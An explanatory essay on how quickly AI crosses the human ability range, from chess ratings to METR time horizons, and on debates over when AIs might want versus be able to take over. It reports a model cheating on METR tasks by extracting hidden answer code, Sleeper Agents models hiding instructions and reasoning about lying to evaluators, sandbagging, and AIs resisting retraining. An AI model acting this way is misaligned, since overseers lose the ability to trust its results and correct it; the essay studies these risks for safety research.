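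Yudkowsky's essay claims that the human range covers a small distance in brain design, but it doesn't say how long AI would take to cross it. In his own essay, Alexander gives an example of what the claim might mean for AI, in which a system could reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's level on 2 January. But a small distance in brain design means a short time only if AI developers have a similarly small distance to cover, and they may not. Even if two finished designs are similar, getting from one to the other can be hard for someone building from scratch.

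Grace makes this objection with an analogy to a yard of rocket cars that look nearly identical, though some go at hundreds of miles per hour and others barely move. Suppose you are building your own car, and it is still slower than all of them. It would be a mistake to expect it to go hundreds of miles per hour soon after it reaches two. A slow rocket car may just have a broken fuel tank, which somebody can fix in an afternoon because the car is already designed, whereas your car has no rocket. Similarly, the brain of somebody who has just died is very similar to a living one, but AI passed the level of a dead person long ago without quickly reaching the level of a living one.

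Grace also explains why people would differ in intelligence even if designing a cleverer brain were extremely hard. New harmful mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection removes them. If many of these mutations affect the brain, the balance between mutation and selection leaves a spread of ability in the population. That spread depends on how often mutations appear, how much harm they do and how strongly selection acts against them, not on how hard it would be to design a better brain.

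This is a good reply to the argument from similar brains, but it does not show that AI will cross the range slowly. AI Impacts accepts that human variation alone is weak evidence about the pace of AI progress. The evidence for a slow crossing is the record of past programs, which is limited because it covers only a handful of skills.

Alexander found both Yudkowsky's argument and Grace's data persuasive and looked for ways to reconcile them. He thought mutations left too much unexplained, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still seemed immeasurably greater than the gap between that person and Einstein.

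One of Alexander's suggestions is that chess exaggerates the differences between people. He imagines a child whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it runs only Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. She needs a calculator, so she builds one in the game, and it manages only a few operations a second. Human brains may be similarly limited when they play chess, because they evolved for other things. A bad player might be using almost none of the brain's power, and a master rather more. If so, the human range should be much narrower in skills that brains evolved for. His own counterexample was driving, which relies on recognising objects and moving around them. In 2017 he thought self-driving cars had stalled for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

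Alexander also considered the possibility that the human range really is enormous. On an imaginary scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimp 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI that gained points steadily would then spend most of its development within the human range. That would allow a long window for working with near-human-level AI, but he pointed out that if evolution took humans so far beyond chimps in such a short time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists. He compared it to a hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding more hydrogen.

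The formula needs a scale, and nobody has one for general intelligence that works as well as Elo does for chess. Alexander tried the encephalisation quotient, which compares brain size with body size and is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimps and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimp is bigger as a ratio (fivefold against threefold), but the step from chimp to human is bigger as a difference (5 points against 2).

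Neuron counts offer another way to estimate the width of the human range. *How wide is human level intelligence*, by the pseudonymous writer tickybob, notes that the standard deviation of cortical neuron counts in humans is 10% to 17%, so somebody three standard deviations above average has roughly two to three times as many neurons as somebody three below. That would make the human range look narrow, though tickybob adds that many other factors affect intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that such scales rest on a more basic assumption that intelligences fall into a single order from lower to higher. A chess program that is better than a person at one thing and worse at another may have no single place in that order.

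### Hardware, brain size and a faster crossing

Grace did not assume that general AI would cross the human range as slowly as chess programs did. She thought progress in chess and Go might have come mostly from better hardware, while progress in general AI might come from better algorithms or more training data, which could improve at a different speed.

She also suspected that the methods brains use might gain more from extra computing power. Chess programs of the time gained only 30 to 60 Elo points each time their hardware doubled. Grace made a rough estimate of how much a human would gain from a brain twice the size:

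1. The standard deviation of human brain size is about 10%, so on a logarithmic scale a doubling is about seven standard deviations.
2. Brain size has a correlation of roughly one third with intelligence, so seven standard deviations of brain size would go with about two standard deviations of intelligence.
3. One standard deviation of chess strength is about 300 Elo points. If each standard deviation of intelligence is worth half of that, two are worth about 300 points.

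The result is five to ten times the 30 to 60 points that chess programs gained from each doubling of computing power. If computing power doubles every two years and nothing else improves, a program that gains 60 points per doubling needs about 35 doublings, or 69 years, to cross the 2,082 points of the chess range. At 30 points per doubling, it would take about 139 years. At 300 points, it would take seven doublings, or 14 years. Chess programs actually took 49 years, so on these assumptions better algorithms must also have contributed.

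The estimate for brains is much weaker than the one for programs. Programmers can run the same chess program on a faster computer and measure how much it improves, but nobody can double the size of a person's brain to see how much their chess improves. Grace had to extrapolate from differences between people to a change of seven standard deviations, far outside the range in which most people fall. The correlations also don't prove that extra brain tissue causes extra intelligence. Grace called each of them problematic and left open whether human intelligence scales better than existing algorithms. Her argument is about AI based on an understanding of human intelligence, so it may not apply to other kinds of AI.

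AI Impacts mentions another reason past crossings may be a poor guide. If AI systems start to improve themselves, progress might speed up greatly just as they reach the human range. In the formula, the range would stay the same width but the speed would rise, so an average taken from decades of human research would give far too long a window.

### Years of research and a day of training

The times in the table cover years of research, in which people built one program after another. DeepMind's AlphaZero crossed the whole range in chess in a single training run. It began with the rules and random moves, and learned by playing against itself. DeepMind reported in December 2017 that it reached a superhuman level within 24 hours. AI Impacts puts its eventual rating at just below 3500. Even if AlphaZero had needed the full 24 hours to get from a rating of 800 to 2882, it would have gained about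 87 points an hour, twice what earlier programs gained in an average year.

AlphaStar was slower, but it still progressed quickly compared with earlier StarCraft bots, which programmers had been working on for about two decades. Kotaku Australia reported that a later version, with limits on its speed, reached Grandmaster rank in StarCraft II in just over six weeks. It had first studied human players and then played against itself.

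Chess programs had finished crossing the human range 11 years before AlphaZero, so AlphaZero did not shorten the time they took. By the time they did, people had spent half a century playing against weaker programs and finding their faults. Alexander notes that even after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, people knew "anti-computer" strategies that exploited the programs' weaknesses, and for a time a team of a human and a computer could beat either alone.

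If AlphaZero had been the first chess program ever built, machines would have gone from losing to children to beating every human from one day to the next. The program would have played at the level of an average club player for perhaps an hour, which is too short for its developers to have learned much about programs at that level.

The developers could have learned more by saving copies of the program during training. A saved copy, or checkpoint, stays at the strength it had when it was saved, so they could test it for as long as they liked. The speed of training would then matter less, but only if they held back the finished program until they had studied the weaker copies. Otherwise, they would be studying its earlier mistakes while it was already in use.

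Decades of research do not guarantee a useful window either. For most of that half century, programmers wrote the rules by which chess programs judged a position, while AlphaZero learned to judge positions for itself. You might learn nothing about AlphaZero from a fault in one of the hand-written rules. Time counts for test-and-fix work only if people have an intermediate system of the kind they are about to make stronger. According to Leike, large training runs for language models usually take months, which gives developers more opportunities to test a checkpoint than AlphaZero's single day did, if they are willing to wait for the results.

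## How fast language models have crossed the human range, skill by skill

Researchers at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, have built a scale for language models that is similar to an Elo rating but uses scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. No model has been tested on every benchmark, so the method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together, by finding the values that best fit the known scores. This lets you compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

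A capability score, such as the 2.54 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, means little until you know where people fall on the same scale. In *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab collected people's scores on the same benchmarks from earlier studies and entered each group of people in the database as if it were another model.

| Group | Who is in it | Capability | When AI reaches it |
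|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | Crowd workers and other non-specialists | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | Highly educated people outside their own field | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | PhD-level specialists and expert professionals | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performer | The best individual results | 4.53 | October 2027 (projected) |

The dates come from a straight line through the three best models at each point in time. The whole period, from December 2022 to October 2027, is 58 months. AI took 14 months to get from the average human to the skilled generalist and 15 months to get from there to the domain expert. The Lab projects that getting from the domain expert to the best people will take another 29 months, half of the total.

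The last date is the least certain. The Lab gives a range of May 2027 to March 2028, but this does not include possible error in the top performers' estimated capability. That estimate is based on a three-time olympiad gold medallist's 90% on the hardest level of a set of competition problems and the top player's 90% on a geography test. The line rises by about 0.8 a year, so an error of half a point in the estimate would move the date by about seven months. Most of the other groups also have only two to four scores each, and one of the skilled generalists' scores comes from a single computer science student.

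The pace may also have changed since August 2025, when GPT-5, the strongest model in the Lab's database, was released. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 investigating AI research at Anthropic. It found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If the whole frontier had sped up by that much, AI would have reached the level of the top performers in about November 2026, and the window would shrink to 47 months. But the author and investor Ramez Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, so the frontier probably sped up less.

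A deeper objection is that the method puts every skill on a single scale, although AI's abilities are very uneven. The Lab removed 8 of its 38 benchmarks because their questions are trivial for people but hard for models. When it included them, the method rated the average human above the domain expert. Average people had mostly taken the common-sense tests, which count as hard because AI did badly on them, while the experts had mostly taken difficult science tests.

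The Lab was right to exclude these benchmarks from a scale for technical skill, but this also excludes skills in which AI was slow to catch up. The 58 months therefore apply only to technical and scientific test questions. They don't apply to whole jobs. When a reader of the study objected that average humans, generalists and experts are all still employable, the Lab agreed that models at "domain expert" level cannot replace experts in their actual work, which involves ambiguity and long stretches of effort that benchmarks leave out.

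### One to two years to expert level

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) report a much shorter time in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. They found that when AI has overtaken experts at a well-specified task, it has repeatedly gone from well below expert level to at least expert level in about one to two years.

This is consistent with the 58 months because Margondai and colleagues measure from a model that already has some of the skill up to the expert, whereas the Policy Lab measures from a crowd worker up to the best individual. The closest match in the Lab's figures is the 15 months from skilled generalist to domain expert, which falls inside Margondai and colleagues' range.

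The table below gives results for individual skills. Most come from Margondai and colleagues. The latest puzzle result is from Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, and the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported the FrontierMath scores.

| Skill | Human baseline | AI results |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 65% for PhD-level experts | 39% in late 2023, about 88% in December 2024 |
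| Olympiad mathematics | Gold-medal standard: 35 of 42 points | 28 points in 2024, 35 in 2025 |
| Research mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4) | No human score for this set | About 5% in July 2025, 97.6% in September 2026 |
| Unfamiliar puzzles (ARC-AGI) | 62% of human attempts succeeded on version 2 | Under 5% on version 2 in 2025, 62.7% on version 3 in September 2026 |
| Samples of professional work (GDPval) | Professionals with 14 years' experience on average | As good or better in just under half of tasks in 2025 |
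| Household tasks (robots) | People do them routinely | 12% in 2026 |

The olympiad result is among the most reliable, because the problems were new and the competition certified the 2025 score. But the 2024 silver and the 2025 gold are not quite comparable. In 2024, experts had to translate the problems into a formal language for Google DeepMind's systems, which then worked on them for days. In 2025, its model read the problems in ordinary language and finished within the human contestants' time limit. Olympiad contestants are already exceptional, so the medal standards cover only the top of the human range, and the one year between silver and gold is weak evidence of how long AI took to get there from school mathematics.

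It is harder to date when models crossed the human range in research mathematics, because few people have taken the same tests. In a 2025 exercise on FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems, about 40 strong students and specialists worked in teams for four and a half hours with internet access. Between them they solved 35% of the problems. This is a useful baseline for the benchmark, but not for Tier 4, its hardest set, and the teams would surely have solved more with more time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of Tier 4, so that set can no longer measure how much further AI has to go.

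Thezvi's newsletter *AI #196* reported in November 2026 that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had gone unproved since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and Anthropic later used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the proof is sound, AI has helped do something in mathematics that no human had managed, and the Policy Lab's date of October 2027 for the top performers looks too late for this skill. Because Alpoge was involved, the result doesn't establish what Claude could have done alone. The same newsletter describes AIs as "remarkably bad" at writing.

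The puzzle scores come from different versions of ARC-AGI, so they show only roughly how fast models improved. The latest score also depends on the harness, the software that gives the model the puzzle and carries out its moves. GPT-6 Astra got 62.7% with the neutral harness and 99.9% with one that rival developers cannot use. By either score, a weakness that seemed likely to last at the end of 2025 had shrunk a great deal within a year.

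Margondai and colleagues are warier of companies' results about their own systems. In one study of medical diagnosis, a system of AI models got at least 80% of 304 difficult published cases right, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. But Microsoft-affiliated researchers were evaluating Microsoft's own system. The physicians were also generalists who were not allowed to use search engines or consult colleagues, so the human baseline was well below what a doctor could do in practice. GDPval is OpenAI's own benchmark, and its most informative result is perhaps the trend, with performance roughly tripling between the 2024 and 2025 generations of models.

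### Measuring skill by the length of the task

Software projects need a different measure, because a model may fix a small bug better than most programmers and still fail at a project that would take them a week. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The AI usually takes much less time.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One nine-minute task was to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task was to make a program for testing trading strategies run much faster. Kwa and colleagues timed professionals on most of the tasks and estimated the rest, then gave the same tasks to AI models about eight times each. For every model they fitted a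 curve relating its chance of success to the length of the task:

*p* = σ(β (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%.

The same curve gives the time horizon at any other success rate. With logarithms to base 2, β averages about 0.6 on these tasks, so each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. The odds are one to one at the 50% horizon and four to one at the 80% horizon. Raising them that much takes about 2.3 halvings of task length, so the 80% horizon is about five times shorter. Kwa and colleagues measured a similar gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. OpenAI's o3, which has a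 50% horizon of 110 minutes, would have an 80% horizon of roughly 22 minutes.

On one-hour tasks, o3 meets a standard of 50% success but not one of 80%. Somebody studying its failures may be content with 50%, but somebody who wants to use its work without checking every result needs far more than 80%. If the curve held up to 99%, the horizon would be about 200 times shorter than at 50%, or half a minute for o3. METR has too few suitable tasks to measure success rates that high.

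A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Time horizons have grown exponentially. GPT-2's was two seconds in 2019. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the time horizon doubled every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025. In January 2026, using more tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series, but 89 days since 2024.

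With a doubling time, you can work out how long AI will take to get from one length of task to another. Going from one hour to a working month of 167 hours takes about 7.4 doublings. That is about 50 months at the older pace of one doubling every 207 days, and less than two years at one every 89 days. Going from a 50% success rate to an 80% success rate on tasks of the same length takes 2.3 doublings, or about 16 months at the older pace and 7 at the newer one.

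### METR's warning about its longest measurements

METR estimates the task length at which a model's success rate drops to half, so it needs tasks that the model fails. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and the strongest models could already do nearly everything in the expanded set. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

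The choice of success rate matters here too. Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about four hours, which is well within the task lengths METR can test, but five times that would be 20 hours, which is beyond that range.

Cheating also makes a model's ability hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted these attempts. Counting cheating runs as successes would overstate the model's ability, but counting them all as failures could understate it, because the model may also be able to do the tasks honestly.

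METR published harder tests in November 2026, along with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the main results, which are that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, models would complete tasks that take a person a working month by about spring 2027, while Kwa and colleagues had expected this between mid-2028 and mid-2031. But most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so the longest measurements now depend partly on guesses about how long people would take.

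### A working week on the tests and two hours in the office

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the success rate of the company's agents on internal research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours. Fitting a curve like METR's to the two October figures, using the middle of each range, gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, a small fraction of a working week.

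Part of the gap may come from who does the task in the human baseline. METR's contractors are skilled but don't know the project when they start a task. When METR tried its method on problems in its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. A task that takes a contractor 40 hours might therefore take a maintainer between two and eight hours. If OpenAI's time estimates assume researchers who already know the code, its two-hour figure and METR's one-week figure may be much closer than they look.

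Naam doubts that this is enough. He estimates 80% horizons on real work of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Forecasters who extend METR's chart using general capability scores get horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied, which a fixed difference between contractors and maintainers would not explain. His figures cover only two companies and a few months, and people may give an agent harder jobs as it improves. Even so, the figures are a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of project you can hand to an agent.

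An AI can also outperform human experts on a research problem when time or money is short, yet fall behind them when there is more of it. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison on machine-learning research tasks in which the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, people scored twice as high as the agents. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a 2026 experiment in which METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model, which volunteers had already made very fast. The best run gained about 1.5%. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1%, though it calls that figure very uncertain. AI was better value than people only on small budgets, up to about $3,300 for the best model.

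### What the fast crossings have in common

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared progress in nine benchmarks and in Tesla's self-driving software up to mid-2025. In science questions, mathematics contests and coding, time horizons ranged from about 50 to more than 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, which put them about two years behind. Self-driving horizons doubled more slowly, about every 20 months. Robots are also behind, managing only 12% of household tasks in the 2026 figures, but we can't work out how fast they are improving from a single figure.

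The crossings were probably fast because a computer can easily grade the work. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every attempt, and a program can instantly check whether a sum is right or code passes its tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports MIT Technology Review's account of METR's November tests, which included some tasks whose results even experts find hard to grade reliably. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Faisal adds that Claude Opus 5.5 came out "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where all models had been clearly below it a year earlier. So AI is improving at these tasks too, but METR has too few of them to say how fast.

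Short tasks probably help as well. An agent that makes a mistake in the second hour of a 30-hour project may build on it for the other 28, and a trainer can run many one-minute exercises in the time one long exercise takes. Plentiful data may also help. Language models learn from thousands of times more words than a child hears, but nobody has a comparable record of people doing physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

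These explanations are inferences. None of the studies here changed how easy a skill was to grade while keeping task length and the amount of data the same, and the three tend to go together. There are awkward cases for each of them:

- **Grading:** Chess has always had a clear result at the end of every game, yet programs took decades to cross the human range. Cheap grading may matter only when developers have a method that can learn from it.
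- **Task length and messiness:** Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on tasks with more of the complications of real work, but improved on them at about the same rate. These tasks still had automatic scoring, so the result doesn't tell us how models would do on work that needs human judgement.
- **Data:** Tesla can collect driving data from its customers' cars, and self-driving was still the slowest skill METR compared.

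The choice of benchmarks may also make fast crossings seem more typical than they are. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, and that people may tend to build benchmarks in areas where they expect progress. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that benchmarks mostly don't measure.

If quick, automatic grading is the main cause of rapid progress, a skill's slow progress in the past may be a poor guide to how long it will stay within the human range. A mathematician may need months to judge a long proof, but a computer can check one written in Lean automatically. Once models could write proofs in Lean, developers could reward them for correct ones without waiting for a mathematician. There is still no automatic way to judge whether a research direction is worth a year's work.

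## Which skills must be near human level, and in what order

If some part of alignment work needs several skills to be near human level at once, it can only be done while the windows for those skills overlap. That overlap can be short even if every window is long.

Write the window in each skill as an interval from *a* to *b*. It opens at *a*, when AI is first good enough at the skill to be worth studying or using, and closes at *b*, when skilled people can no longer judge its work. All the skills are near human level together only between the latest opening and the earliest closing:

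*shared time = earliest b − latest a* (or zero, if the result is negative)

Here is a hypothetical example with three skills, counting in months from the first opening:

- programming: months 0 to 36
- deceiving people: months 18 to 54
- alignment research: months 35 to 71

Each of the three windows lasts three years, and almost six years pass between the first opening and the last closing. But all three are open together for only one month, because the research window opens at month 35 and the programming window closes at month 36.

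Adding a skill to the list can shorten the time during which AI is near human level at all of them, but can never lengthen it. Suppose AI stays near human level at each skill for three years, and the starting dates fall at random within a four-year period. With three skills, the first and last starting dates are two years apart on average. With ten skills, they are about 3.3 years apart on average, which is longer than the three years AI spends near human level at any one skill.

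AI systems do seem to reach human level at different times in different skills. METR's comparison of domains put operating a computer through its screen about two years behind coding and mathematics. If AI stayed near human level for two years in each skill, and got there two years earlier in coding than in computer use, it would leave that range in coding just as it entered it in computer use. MIRI expects weak AIs to have "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills" and strong ones to fall well outside the human range. If MIRI is right, there may never be much time when all the necessary skills are near human level at once.

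### Why the overall change can still be gradual

Grace drew a more reassuring conclusion from the same unevenness. Grace argued that if many narrow skills each move gradually through the human range at different times, their combination probably won't change much faster than the individual skills do.

The hypothetical example supports her claim. Suppose AI improves steadily from the bottom to the top of each window, and general performance is the average of the three skills. At month 36, AI has reached the top in programming, is halfway there in deception and has barely started on research, so the average is about 51% of the way up. The average reaches the top at month 71, so the full crossing takes almost twice as long as it does for any one skill. If general performance depends on the weakest skill instead, the crossing runs from month 35 to month 71, which is still three years.

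If all the windows have the same length *L*, and their openings are spread over a shorter time *S*, the whole transition takes *L* + *S* and all the windows are open together for *L* − *S*. Each extra month of spread therefore makes the transition a month longer and the overlap a month shorter. Grace's argument is evidence against a sudden jump in what AI can do overall, and it suggests that people will have years to notice and respond. It doesn't show that one system will ever be near human level at everything at once.

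Her argument assumes that progress in each skill is gradual, but the essay *Intermediate Superintelligence* gives a reason why it may not be. A weak programmer might plan a project with twice as many steps as necessary and spend twice as long on each, so the project takes four times as long. On a larger project with more layers of planning, the differences multiply further, and a small gain in ability can turn an impossible task into an easy one. AI might then go from incompetent to highly competent at a task within one generation of models. But the essay still predicts that AI will climb a "ladder of engineering tasks" over years, if not decades, because harder tasks need more ability. That would give people practice at managing systems that are cleverer than they are in only some ways.

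Scott Alexander's forecast in *My AI Opinions* needs careful reading for the same reason. He estimates the time from AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gives a 25% chance that this will take less than a year, 50% less than four years and 75% less than ten.

The median of four years can overstate the useful window, because it runs from when nearly all the skills have reached a professional level to when nearly all have passed the best humans. In the hypothetical example, the equivalent gap for all three skills runs from month 35 to month 71, and people can no longer judge the AI's programs after the first month. Alexander allows for an uneven, or "spiky", AI of this kind.

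### Which skills each use needs

Most uses of near-human AI don't need every skill to be near human level. For example, someone who wants to judge a model's programs needs its programming to be near human level, but it doesn't matter if the model is already superhuman at translation.

To study deception, researchers need a model that can deceive, but not so well that the people and tools checking it miss the deception. The upper limit on its skill therefore depends on what those checkers can catch, not on how well the best human liar deceives. Better tools raise that limit and give researchers more time before models pass it.

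*Sleeper Agents*, an experiment Anthropic's researchers published in January 2024, is an example from this window. According to MIRI, a model given secret instructions in training kept them hidden during evaluations and reasoned, incompetently, about when to lie to its evaluators so that they would release it. MIRI warns that the first AIs to plot in this way are relatively bad at it, which leads some observers to conclude too soon that the behaviour isn't threatening. But researchers need models that lie badly, so the best time to study deception may be while it still looks harmless.

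Studying deception in technical work may require understanding both deception and the work itself. For example, a checker who can't follow a program's code may not notice when a model has only hidden a fault it claims to have fixed.

The window for using a model in research opens only when its research skill reaches expert level. People must also be able to tell if it is deliberately doing poor work (sandbagging). The approach depends on the model reaching that level before it can deceive its checkers.

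The table applies these requirements to the hypothetical example.

| Use of the AI | Skills that must be in their windows | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Judging its programs | Programming | 36 months (0 to 36) |
| Studying deception in ordinary conversation | Deception | 36 months (18 to 54) |
| Studying deception in programming | Programming and deception | 18 months (18 to 36) |
| Research, if checkers can catch sandbagging | Research and deception | 19 months (35 to 54) |
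| Research, if checkers must also follow its code | All three | 1 month (35 to 36) |

The dates are invented, and the requirements are based on reasoning about each job, not on measurements of how well people do it. But the table shows why a developer needs to know which window will close first. Better lie detection that kept the deception window open for another year would give 31 months of research instead of 19. If people must also follow the code, the same improvement would add no time, because the programming window closes first. If research skill arrived at month 55, people would never have an expert researcher whose sandbagging they could catch, even though every window still lasted three years.

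Alexander also thinks the order matters a great deal. He asks whether the least capable AI that can solve the alignment problem will arrive before the "point of no return", after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. The AI that solves alignment might not need to be smarter than the best human researchers, because developers could run millions of copies of it for the equivalent of centuries.

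He sees reasons why skill at alignment research might come late. The research is partly philosophical, so companies can't train for it as easily as for tasks with clear answers. AIs might be able to sandbag successfully before they can do this research well. But companies are already training models to do machine-learning research, and some of that skill should carry over. Parts of alignment research, such as working out what happens inside a model, also have fairly objective measures of success.

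Alexander adds that even a misaligned AI has a reason to do good alignment research, since it would want its successor to share its aims. It would have to do the real research in secret and give people a convincing fake, which is harder than just working badly. But an AI that doesn't expect to influence how its successor turns out lacks this reason, and could deliberately do poor work.

### When AIs want to take over and when they can

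Shlegeris made a different argument about order in his 2025 exchange with people from MIRI. As AI becomes more capable, it may start wanting to act against people, and it may become able to succeed. Shlegeris saw no strong reason to expect these to happen at similar levels of capability, especially if developers are trying to prevent a takeover. Individual humans are clever enough to plot against other people, but generally not clever enough to overpower humanity.

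Suppose AIs become able to overpower people long before they want to. People could then ask non-hostile AIs more capable than themselves for help with alignment. But people couldn't learn directly from watching hostile AIs, because none would exist yet. They would also have to finish the work before any AI wanted to take over, because the first one that did would already be able to. Shlegeris acknowledged that AIs might somehow be useless for alignment research even if they were far better than people at most things.

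Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris, thought something close to this was fairly likely. He gave about a 60% chance that, in the vast majority of situations, AIs won't scheme until somewhat after they outperform top human experts at nearly everything. He gave about a 35% chance that this happens and people also have enough time to hand alignment work over to such AIs successfully. His estimates therefore imply about a 58% chance (35 ÷ 60) of a successful handover if scheming does arrive late.

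If AIs want to take over long before they can, researchers could repeatedly test for plotting and fix it in systems too weak to succeed. Shlegeris thought people would have a good chance of catching the AIs if they were much worse than people at most things, and he gave this approach "a reasonable shot of working".

Some forecasters expect AI to develop roughly in this order. *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that even supporters of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, expect several competing AIs to become more power-seeking over a period of years, which would give people many chances to catch them. Alexander gives a 50% chance of a major AI disaster or near-disaster before the point of no return. He argues that most AIs should expect to be replaced by a newer model, so even a rational one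 that wanted to cause trouble might act now on a small chance of success instead of waiting.

AIs that can't yet take over may still be able to stop researchers from correcting them. MIRI argues that an AI with the wrong goal will want to prevent any change to that goal. If it learns to hide its aims or resist retraining well before it can overpower anyone, the period when researchers can usefully iterate ends then. Even if ten years pass between an AI first wanting to take over and being able to, researchers may get only one useful year.

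If AI starts wanting to take over at the same capability level at which it could succeed, people can't study plotting in weaker AIs or get willing help from AIs strong enough to overpower them. They can still practise on ordinary failures such as flattery and cheating on tests, but the first AI that tries to take over may also be the first that can. People would see the same thing if an AI had wanted to take over for years but hid its hostility until it was strong enough to win.

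Shlegeris pointed out that whether two levels are too close together depends on the pace of progress. If AI would take two years to get from one level to the other at today's speed, it would take six months at four times that speed, and researchers would have time to try three remedies instead of twelve.

### How wide can the gap be?

Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who led *AI 2027*, raised a problem with the case in which AIs want to take over before they are able to. If the gap between the two stages is narrow, an AI that starts plotting is already nearly capable enough to succeed, so researchers may not catch it. If the gap is wide, catching it is easier, but the AIs they study are very different from the ones that will eventually be able to take over. A remedy that worked on the weak AIs would also have to work on the later ones.

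Shlegeris needs a gap that is neither too narrow nor too wide, but developers could cross it in small steps by retesting a remedy on each new generation. He thought machine learning did not usually produce many large changes at once. He also complained that Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky treated separate capabilities as one. An AI may be far better than people at programming and still bad at deceiving them.

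Yudkowsky doubted that events would be so orderly. He asked whether Shlegeris expected only one thing to go wrong at a time, with widely separated dates for when AIs would improve themselves, outsmart any individual person, outsmart humanity as a whole, and become able to take over. People trying to fix several dangers would prefer such separation, although using several skills together requires the periods when those skills are near human level to overlap.

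How capable an AI must be to take over also depends on the world around it. Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for Asterisk, thinks there is a huge range of capability in which AIs exceed human experts but can't take over by themselves. For example, a takeover plan that relies on bioengineering might need many slow laboratory experiments, however clever the AI is. What happens within that range depends on how people respond, both on their own and working with other AIs.

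If Collier is right, people can widen the gap by making a takeover harder as well as by delaying AI's wish to attempt one. But a defender of the book argued in an exchange with her that a failed takeover attempt might teach people something useful, but would not give them real experience of AIs strong enough to succeed. A wider gap gives people more time to learn, but the objection still applies.

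### Would three years make a difference?

The exchange with MIRI also produced a disagreement about how much a period of near-human AI would help. The MIRI essay's defenders conceded that it exaggerated how quickly AI goes from first being able to do a task to far surpassing people at it. One of them offered to change the claim to "within just a handful of years", and asked whether even three years of near-human AI would change the conclusion.

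Shlegeris thought an AI takeover was about three times less likely with a three-year window, though he found the question much more complicated to work out in that case. His overall estimate at the time was about 35%, which he didn't split into worlds with and without a window. If he thought they were equally likely, his figures would imply a risk of 17.5% with a window and 52.5% without one. Even the lower figure is a terrible risk to take with everyone's lives, so someone could accept his estimate and still want development to stop.

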